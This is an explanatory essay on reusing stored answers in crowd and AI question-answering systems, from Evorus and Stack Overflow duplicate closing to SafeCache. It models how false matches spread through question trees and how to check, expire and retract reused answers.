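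To test the whole medical system, the researchers followed the method of a 2017 competition in which graders scored answers to real health questions on a scale of 0 to 3, with 3 for a correct and complete answer. The system averaged 0.827, which was 29.8% above the competition's best official score of 0.637 but still low. If every answer had earned either 3 or 0, that average would mean that about 28% of them were right.

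Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman attribute the gain partly to better matching and partly to using only reliable sources, since a program that can choose only among vetted answers has fewer chances to return a bad one. The same would be true of a store that accepted only answers a second worker had checked.

### A chat assistant run by a crowd

Evorus had people check stored answers before they reached the asker. It was a chat assistant on Google Hangouts that any volunteer could message about anything. Up to five workers from Mechanical Turk joined each conversation, proposed replies and voted on them (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018, *Evorus*). An upvote counted as 1 and a downvote as −0.5. A worker's reply went to the user once its total reached 0.4 times the number of workers present, so with four workers it needed 1.6, or two upvotes. Proposing a reply automatically counted as its first upvote.

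Programs could also propose replies, and one of them, Chorus Bot, reused replies people had written before. It drew on 3,814 user messages from an earlier crowd-run assistant, each stored with one to five replies that workers had accepted without a downvote. For each new message, the bot averaged the embeddings of its words, found the two replies whose original messages had the closest averages, and proposed one of them at random. Averaging ignores word order, so "Can dogs eat what cats eat?" and "Can cats eat what dogs eat?" would have the same average.

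A matcher this crude was acceptable because workers could ignore its bad proposals. Evorus also had a program that cast votes, but only on replies that people had written, so a reused reply always needed human votes, one in the first phase of the trial and two in the second.

In the first phase, Evorus called one of four bots at random every half minute. The researchers compared 113 such conversations with 129 later ones in which they had switched off all automation:

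| | With automation | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted replies that came from bots | 12.44% | none |
| Human upvotes per accepted reply | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Cost per accepted reply | $0.142 | $0.211 |

The cost per reply fell by about a third. The two groups of conversations took place months apart with mostly different users, though, so automation may not explain all of the difference. Users also wrote more messages per conversation in the automated phase. Multiplying out the averages gives a cost per conversation of roughly $2.20 with automation and $2.74 without, a saving of about 20%. (This takes the number of bot replies per conversation to be 1.9, as the 12.44% implies. The paper prints 13.58, which would make bots responsible for half of all replies and is probably a misprint.)

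Little of this came from reusing workers' answers. The 12.44% of replies that were automatic came from all four bots. If the bots made the same number of proposals, their acceptance rates imply that Chorus Bot supplied about 23% of the automatic replies, or 2.8% of all replies.

Workers accepted 72.04% of the replies that other workers proposed and 30.99% of Chorus Bot's. They accepted 33.33% from a bot that used the same search on transcripts of celebrity interviews, and 41.67% from one that picked a stock phrase such as "Thanks" without reading the conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that raters often found commonplace replies acceptable. A vague reply is more easily accepted than a specific one, and the votes measure only whether a reply is acceptable at that point in the conversation, not whether the old message and the new one meant the same.

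Adopting a stricter rule, which required two human upvotes for a bot's reply, seems to have helped. Under that rule, Chorus Bot had the highest acceptance rate of the four bots. The second phase also changed other things, including how Evorus chose which bot to call, so the extra vote may not be the whole reason.

Huang and colleagues conclude that automation didn't make the conversations worse. Their main evidence is a set of ratings by Mechanical Turk workers on a five-point scale:

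| | With automatic replies (54 conversations) | Without (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.57 | 3.47 |
| Clarity | 3.74 | 4.04 |
| Responsiveness | 3.52 | 3.88 |
| Comfort | 3.66 | 3.56 |

Satisfaction and comfort were slightly higher, but clarity and responsiveness fell by 0.30 and 0.36 points, as one would expect if some replies didn't quite address the user's message. In the second phase, Evorus made the test fairer by assigning conversations to automation at random, and asked the users themselves for ratings. Only 13 responded, far too few to detect even a large difference. The four who had received automated conversations rated their satisfaction 4.50 on average, and the other nine rated theirs 4.00.

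Some bad replies reached users. One user asked for the features of the new iPhone, and after workers had listed those of the iPhone X, a bot added that there was no iPhone 7, which had been true until September 2016. A worker then told the user that some of the automatic replies made no sense. People in a conversation can correct such an error a moment later, but a worker in a question tree who receives a stale answer has nobody to tell them it is out of date.

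The voting program also had an explicit cost rule. A correct automatic vote saved 600 of the points that Evorus converted into workers' pay, and a mistaken one wasted about 889 on average. On those figures, automatic votes save money if more than 60% of them are correct, and the setting that the researchers chose had a precision of 82.3% on past data. But the rule counts only wasted pay, so L in the earlier cost rule covers the operator's loss but not any harm to the user who receives the bad reply.

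Language models have since made crowds unnecessary for most open-ended chat, so recent research on reuse mostly concerns answers that models wrote. Apple's Krites is the closest successor because people may have vetted its stored answers, but its simulated tests don't show how well those answers served new askers.

### Closing duplicates on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has the largest human-run system for reusing answers. As on AskUbuntu, users close a repeated question and link it to the original. The site had over 17 million questions in early 2019. In *Can Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow Benefit the Software Development Community?* (2019), Abric, Clark and colleagues reported that about 53% of closed questions had been closed as duplicates.

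People recognise matches that a search for shared words would miss. Abric and colleagues compared each duplicate with its original by the cosine of their weighted word counts. The average was 0.204, compared with 0.011 for random pairs. These figures cover the whole text of each question, whereas the Yahoo counts cover titles. Even so, a search with a threshold near 0.9 would have found very few of these duplicates.

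Abric and colleagues argue that closing duplicate questions on Stack Overflow wastes some of their value. About 9% of duplicates get more views than their originals despite being closed. A second wording may match what other people type into a search engine, and a second set of answers may be easier for some readers to understand. The answers to a duplicate and its original had an average similarity of 0.23. Even when the two questions were nearly identical, with a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, the median similarity of their answers was only 0.363. Abric and colleagues take this as a sign that nearly identical questions can attract distinct answers, and they recommend that Stack Overflow revise its policy to account for the benefits of leaving duplicates open.

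The evidence on answers is weaker than it looks, because word counts measure wording, and two programmers can recommend the same fix in different words. The study compares answers to duplicates with answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of 0.010. Comparing two answers to the same question would be more useful. If their similarity were also about 0.36, the low figure for duplicates would reflect how differently people write and wouldn't show whether the old answer helped the new asker.

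There is also a good case for closing duplicate questions. An asker who follows the link gets an answer at once, and volunteers don't have to write it again. Later corrections and votes collect on one page, so readers are less likely to find an outdated copy. The closed question stays on the site with its link, so its wording isn't lost. The 9% of duplicates that attract more views than their originals may be bringing in people who searched in the second wording and sending them to the original. Only the chance of new answers requires leaving the question open, and the evidence for that benefit is the weakest.

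In the study, 31,111 of the 647,664 questions that belonged to a duplicate pair were a duplicate of one question and the original for another. Links therefore form chains, and the last question in a chain may not match the first, as with the temperatures at noon, two o'clock and four. The typical author of a duplicate had previously asked 22 fewer questions than the typical author of an original, although their reputation scores hardly differed. If people who have asked fewer questions also know less about the subject, an answer written for the first asker may assume knowledge that the second doesn't have.

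Many programmers now ask a language model such questions first. A model trained on the site's pages can repeat the substance of an old answer without showing the question it answered.

### Who checked the match

| | Who or what judged the fit | What the asker received | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | A classifier | The old answer, as a reply | Accuracy, coverage, askers' satisfaction |
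| Product questions | A pair scorer and a prediction model | Nothing, as this was an offline test | Accuracy of the matches and of the predicted answers |
| Health questions | A search engine and a classifier | Nothing, as graders stood in for askers | Graders' marks |
| Evorus | Workers, by voting | A chat message | Acceptance, cost, ratings of conversations |
| Stack Overflow | Experienced users | A link to the old question and its answers | Similarity of texts, views |

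Only Stack Overflow routinely shows the asker the old question, so the asker can object if, for example, it concerns a different version of the software. Evorus's users saw an ordinary chat message. Its workers judged a proposed reply against the current conversation, and the description of their screen doesn't mention the old message that the reply had answered. Showing the old question takes almost no extra work. In a question tree, it would give the receiving worker a chance to catch a false match, but it would also reveal some text from another branch.

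The studies mostly measured whether people liked or accepted the answers they received, not how many were false matches. Workers on Evorus rejected about 69% of Chorus Bot's proposals, for example, but that includes replies that expired because another reply had won first. No published figure gives the number of missed matches in use, where someone waited for a fresh answer although a suitable one was already stored. None of the projects took a random sample of reused answers, asked a person the new question afresh and compared the two answers. Evorus came closest by assigning whole conversations at random, in a comparison that involved 13 users.

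## How a wrong match spreads and how it is corrected

A false match in a question tree can spread far before anyone notices it. Suppose a city wants to know how many people could play soccer at once in a new park. One worker must calculate how many fields would fit in the park's 100,000 square metres, and asks "What is the area of a soccer field in square metres?" The program wrongly matches this with a stored question about an American football field and returns 5,351 instead of 7,140.

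The stored answer is correct for the question its author read, and it looks like a fresh one. The worker divides 100,000 by 5,351, gets 18.7, and replies that 18 fields would fit, ignoring the park's shape. The worker above it multiplies by 22 players and reports 396. With the right field area, the replies would have been 14 fields and 308 players. All the arithmetic is right, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem.

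The error can also spread beyond the tree. If the program stores "18 fields" as the answer to the question about the park, a later worker who asks the same question will receive that wrong answer, even though the two questions were matched correctly.

Ought wanted workers to tell the asker how much to rely on a result, since a wrong reply can spoil the whole answer if the workers who use it aren't careful. A false match can make this advice misleading. If a worker wrote "I'm certain of this figure" about American football, and the answer is reused for a question about soccer, the new asker will think the worker was certain of a soccer figure.

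In his 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller warned that even a fairly low rate of false positives "could cascade into sequences of inappropriate actions". He was discussing programs that imitate a worker's next action in an unfamiliar context, but wrongly reused answers can cascade too. The wrong area led to a division that nobody would otherwise have asked for, and its result led to a wrong multiplication. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* similarly reports that when language models solve problems in several steps, a mistake in one step often carries through to the final answer.

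### The chance of at least one wrong reuse

If every worker asks three sub-questions, down to five levels below the root, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions. Suppose 146 questions in the bottom layer receive reused answers, and each of those answers has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁶ ≈ 77%

Such a tree contains 1.46 wrong reuses on average, or 0.4% of its questions, so the cache would be well within an error budget of 1%. At an error rate of 1%, a tree would contain 3.64 wrong reuses on average, and about 97% of trees would contain at least one.

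The error rate would have to fall to about one in 2,850 reuses to bring the 77% down to 5%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, a developer would need about 8,500 labelled matches with no errors, which would cost about $2,300 at 27 cents per judgement. Ought made the general point in its taxonomy that the more often a system calls on workers, the more likely one of them is to fail, so reliability has to increase as the tree grows.

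### How many errors reach the final answer

A wrong sub-answer does no harm if a worker notices it, or if the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. An asker who only wants to know whether the park has room for ten fields will reach the right answer with either area.

An error in the bottom layer has to get past five workers to affect the final answer. If each of them passes on its effect with probability s, it reaches the top with probability s⁵. For the tree above, this gives:

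| Chance that each worker passes an error on | Chance that a given error reaches the top | Chance that at least one error does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% | 58% |
| 50% | 3% | 4.5% |

The danger therefore depends heavily on how much workers notice, which nobody has measured for people in a question tree. The nearest evidence comes from groups of AI agents that pass messages to one another. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six such arrangements of agents answering questions that drew on several Wikipedia articles. When a factual error entered through a single agent, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

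Those drops are small partly because accuracy was low to begin with. Even without planted errors, one model was right only 34% to 38% of the time in two of the arrangements. At a starting accuracy of 35%, a three-point drop means the error spoiled about one in twelve right answers.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 cases in which a language model reached the right answer despite a mistake in its reasoning. In eight, the model repaired the mistake or made it while exploring an idea. Seven mistakes concerned side issues, and seven were calculation errors that didn't change the conclusion. Only two affected the main argument. The sample includes only cases with right answers, so it doesn't show how often mistakes are harmless.

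Failed runs suggest the opposite. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failures of AI agents to the original error. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five steps after that error. Often an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one system, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. A worker in a question tree might also fail to use such evidence, and will often have none.

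The position of an error also matters. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment that interfered with messages at several points. At the most damaging point, success fell to 0% in both a chain of agents and a hierarchy, while at another it stayed between 35% and 76%. With messages corrupted at the most damaging point, a flat arrangement succeeded about 42 percentage points more often. A question tree is a hierarchy. If workers pass on half of all errors, a false match just below the root has a 50% chance of spoiling the final answer, compared with 3% for one in the bottom layer.

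### Popular answers

The figure of 77% is correct only if errors are independent, but a program that compares the same two texts twice will normally make the same decision both times. If the 146 reuses come from only ten different questions, each asked 14 or 15 times, the chance of at least one false match falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. The average number of wrong answers is still 1.46, because each false match now puts 14 or 15 wrong answers into the tree.

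A mistake by the original worker spreads in the same way, even if every match is correct, so errors in the most useful stored answers are the most dangerous.

Several copies of an error are harder to catch than one, because they seem to confirm each other. Yu and colleagues also gave the same error to every agent that received the shared input. Average accuracy then fell by 16 to 27 points, and one model's accuracy in one arrangement fell from 38% to 8%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more copies from that of fewer agents who could object, but reusing a popular stored answer has both effects.

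*AvalancheBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on linked business questions, distinguishes two ways that a wrong result for one question can make another fail. The second question may legitimately need that result, as the question about players needs the number of fields, or it may use a result it should never have used, as in a false match. Errors that spread accounted for a large share of the lost points in the benchmark, and most of that loss fell on the questions that inherited them. Some questions were unaffected because their answers didn't depend on the part that was wrong.

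### Second opinions that aren't independent

A common protection against mistakes is to ask three workers and take the majority answer. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If wrong workers always give the same wrong answer, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If a cache supplies one stored answer to all three requests, the chance of a wrong result is 10%, the same as without voting. It is also 10% if only two of the three votes come from the same stored answer, because those two always form a majority.

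Rewording the question doesn't help a worker check a stored answer. If they doubt the area given for a soccer field and ask "How large is a soccer pitch?", a good matcher will return the same answer. This check becomes less useful as the matcher gets better at recognising rewordings.

TurKit avoids this problem because it pays for identical requests separately. A question tree could let askers mark a request as a second opinion, which would then go to a new worker at full price. Alternatively, the store could keep three independent answers to important questions and reuse all three. That would cost 30 dollars once instead of 10, and voting would still protect against workers' mistakes. It wouldn't protect against a false match, because all three answers, even if correct, would be for a different question.

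### Groups built from chains of matches

A program can reduce the number of pairs people have to judge by putting matching questions into groups. If people have judged that A matches B and that B matches C, the program infers that A matches C, so nobody has to judge that pair.

*Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins* (2014) tested this shortcut on database records, where workers on Mechanical Turk had to decide which records described the same research paper. The program also made negative inferences: if A matches B but B doesn't match C, then A doesn't match C. One paper had 102 records, which form 5,151 pairs, but 101 judgements are enough to link them all. These were the results across the dataset:

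| | Tasks sent to workers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers judge every likely pair | 1,465 | 68.8% | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Program infers what it can | 52 | 63.0% | 90.5% | 74.3% |

Each task contained up to 20 pairs, and three workers did each one for 2 cents. The shortcut cut their total pay from about $88 to $3. Quality fell because the program inferred answers from pairs that workers had misjudged. In a second dataset, of shop products, few records matched, so the shortcut saved only about 9% of the tasks, and F1 hardly changed.

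Questions are harder to group than records. Two records of the same paper belong together, so a chain of matches between records goes wrong only if one of the judgements is mistaken. A chain of questions can go wrong even when every judgement is reasonable, because question A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C. A false match also does more damage when the groups it joins are larger. If it joins 20 questions about soccer fields to 20 about football fields, it creates 400 wrong pairs.

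Later work on matching records allows for mistakes by crowd workers. *Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (2015) treats each judgement as possibly wrong when grouping records, and *Select Your Questions Wisely* (2017) also accounts for such errors when choosing what to ask next. Neither method was designed for questions that are only nearly equivalent.

It is safer to use a group of matched questions to estimate the risk of an error than to give every question in the group the same answer. The Surplus cache, described by Cui and colleagues, takes the safer approach. It adds a question to a group only after a fresh answer has confirmed the match, and it starts a new group after a mismatch. Questions in a group share a record of past errors, but the cache still returns the answer stored with the closest question. Without the shared record, the share of questions for which Surplus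 reused an answer would have been 2.8 percentage points lower on the shuffled streams.

### Right answers that no longer fit

Reusing a stored answer can be wrong even when two questions have the same wording. After a price rise, the stored answer to "What does it cost to post a letter?" is out of date. Two people who ask "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" may need different answers because they take different tablets. A system should give the code to a server room to a member of staff, but not to a visitor who asks in the same words.

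A small difference in the request can also change which answer is safe. "How do I blow up a photo?" should be answered, but the same question about a bridge may call for a refusal. A cache that confuses the two will either refuse a harmless request or help with a dangerous one. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can also deliberately word questions to cause false matches.

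Pan and colleagues built a cache called SafeCache to deal with such cases. It lists the conditions under which a stored answer is valid, such as whom it concerns, what permission the asker had and when the information was current. It then looks for support for each condition in the new request and its context. If the stored answer has M conditions, and mᵢ is the similarity between condition i and its best match in the new request, the overall mismatch is

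(1/M) Σ (1 − mᵢ)

An average can hide a decisive conflict. If an answer has five conditions and four match perfectly, but the fifth fails because the asker has no permission to see the answer, the average mismatch is only 0.2. SafeCache therefore checks separately for explicit contradictions, and if it finds one, it does not reuse the answer without a further check. It sends some doubtful cases to a language model and generates new answers for the rest.

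The test used 3,225 pairs of requests, and the stored answer was valid for the new request in 52% of them. SafeCache has a cautious setting and a balanced one, which allows more checks by the language model. The similarity thresholds in the table are fixed and do not depend on context.

| Reuse rule | Requests that received a valid stored answer | Share of reused answers that were invalid |
|---|---|---|
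| Similarity above 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% |
| Similarity above 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Similarity above 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% |
| SafeCache, cautious | 36.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeCache, balanced | 40.2% | 0.4% |

Without the check for contradictions, the balanced setting gave valid stored answers to only 31.9% of requests, and the invalid share rose to 0.9%. In the cautious setting, all nine of SafeCache's errors concerned the state of a conversation, such as what a customer had already arranged, and none involved outdated facts, permissions or refusals.

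These results probably overstate how well SafeCache works, because the researchers wrote its rules to detect the same kinds of change that the test contained. Pan and colleagues limit their claims to conditions of those kinds. The strictest threshold also did almost as well as SafeCache, which suggests that about three quarters of the valid pairs had almost identical wording. That threshold would do much worse on the looser rewordings that workers are likely to produce.

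In a question tree, the worker who writes an answer could also state its conditions, such as "for adults with no kidney disease" or "prices as of March". A program would then have less to infer. Workers will still miss some conditions because they can't foresee who will ask next.

### Letting the worker check the match

The easiest protection is to show the receiving worker the old question beside its answer. The worker in the park example would see "football field" next to 5,351 and could ask again. This only reveals errors that are visible in the old wording, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake by the first worker, or that an identical question came from someone in different circumstances.

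Displaying the old question can also prevent exact matches. Two workers who received the same area from different stored questions would have different contexts, so an action by one could no longer be reused for the other.

A stronger measure is for the worker to confirm each match before using the answer. Suppose workers catch 80% of false matches and wrongly reject 2% of good ones. In the tree with 146 reuses, the chance of at least one wrong reuse would fall from 77% to 25%. At 27 cents each, the checks would cost about 39 dollars. Replacing the rejected matches would take about four fresh answers, which would cost another 41 dollars. The reuses save 1,460 dollars, so the checks seem well worth the combined cost of about 80 dollars.

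Catching 80% of wrong matches may be difficult when nearly every match is correct. People who see one good match after another may start to approve them out of habit. The language model that checked SafeCache's doubtful cases agreed with the labels in 97% of 1,911 decisions, but only 50 of those decisions involved an invalid answer, and the model approved nine of those 50. When Pan and colleagues replaced the model's check with a fresh answer in every doubtful case, the invalid reuses disappeared, but valid reuse fell by 13 percentage points.

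### Tracing and retracting a wrong answer

When someone finds an error, correcting it only where it showed up is not enough. If a worker replaces 396 players with 308, the store will still return the football answer the next time someone asks about soccer. *FoE* (2026) describes a similar effect in the written reasoning of language models. Correcting an error that had followed from an earlier one did not stop the earlier one from producing new errors. Correcting the earlier error slowed this considerably.

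A program can find the other affected places if it records every context that received a stored answer and the match that justified each reuse. This takes little storage and no human time, and it keeps workers isolated from each other because only the program needs to read the record. Ought also proposed a command that would give a worker a pointer to the whole tree of questions and answers, so that further workers could investigate it piece by piece. They could use it to find out which reused answers a doubtful reply depends on.

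The record shows where an answer went, but not how much influence it had there. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its study of errors among AI agents. It records only whether each agent adopted a false claim, so it may miss an agent that accepted part of the claim or merely relaxed a requirement because of it.

The next step is to mark dependent work as stale, meaning that a worker has to look at it again. Ought's taxonomy includes this step in a design where workspaces stay open after sending a reply. If the worker changes the reply, the system passes the change to the parent workspace and marks that workspace as stale too. If the worker leaves the reply unchanged, the correction stops there.

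A wrong answer in the bottom layer of our tree has five workspaces above it. Reviewing all five at 10 dollars each would cost 50 dollars, but if each review has an even chance of changing the reply, only about two reviews are needed on average. A popular answer costs more to retract because it appears in more places. If it appears in 15, as many as 43 workspaces could need a review.

Retraction has to cover the store as well as the tree, because "18 fields" is now a wrong stored answer, and so is anything later workers built on it. Stored actions are less of a problem, because an action saved under a context containing 5,351 will be reused only if another worker sees that figure.

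Some problems remain even if the record is complete. No single worker sees enough of the tree to decide which stale workspace to review first, so a program has to choose. Some of the budget has to be kept for corrections. Retracting the answer also comes too late if the city has already laid out the park.

Splitting a group after a false match also requires a record of each judgement. With that record, the program can remove the bad link and find which questions are still connected. If it stored only the final group of 40 questions, it can't identify the bad link. To be safe, people could compare every other question in a group with the one that a worker answered. For a group of 20, that takes 19 judgements and costs about 5 dollars, whereas comparing every pair would take 190 and cost about 51.

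### Expiry dates and questions that stay outside the cache

An expiry date limits the harm from outdated answers, even if nobody notices that a fact has changed. Suppose facts of a certain kind change once every two years on average, at unpredictable times. After t years, the chance that a stored fact has changed is

1 − e^(−t/2)

If a fresh answer costs 10 dollars and a wrong one costs 500, reuse stops being worthwhile when the chance that the stored answer is now wrong reaches 2%, which takes about 15 days. If a wrong answer costs 20 dollars, reuse stays worthwhile for about 17 months. These figures assume nothing else about the match is in doubt.

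If answers expire early, workers have to re-answer many questions whose answers haven't changed. When the date of a change is known in advance, as with an election or a new price list, the answer can expire on that date. An answer built from other answers should expire as soon as the first of them does. Cui and colleagues point to a separate system, FreshCache, that limits the risk of reusing outdated answers from the web.

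Some questions are better left out of the cache, including requests for a second opinion and questions whose answers depend on private details. An expiry date doesn't make one person's medical advice suitable for another. A store that serves only one person could still reuse that person's answers if their circumstances haven't changed.

Deciding whether to reuse an answer is hardest near the root. In the tree of 364 questions, a stored answer just below the root replaces 121 workers and saves 1,210 dollars, far more than reuse anywhere lower in the tree. But if the match is wrong, only the worker at the root has a chance to notice before giving the final answer. A designer could require a fresh answer there whenever the final answer will lead to something irreversible, and otherwise pay several people to check the match. Ten checks at 27 cents each would cost 2.70 dollars.
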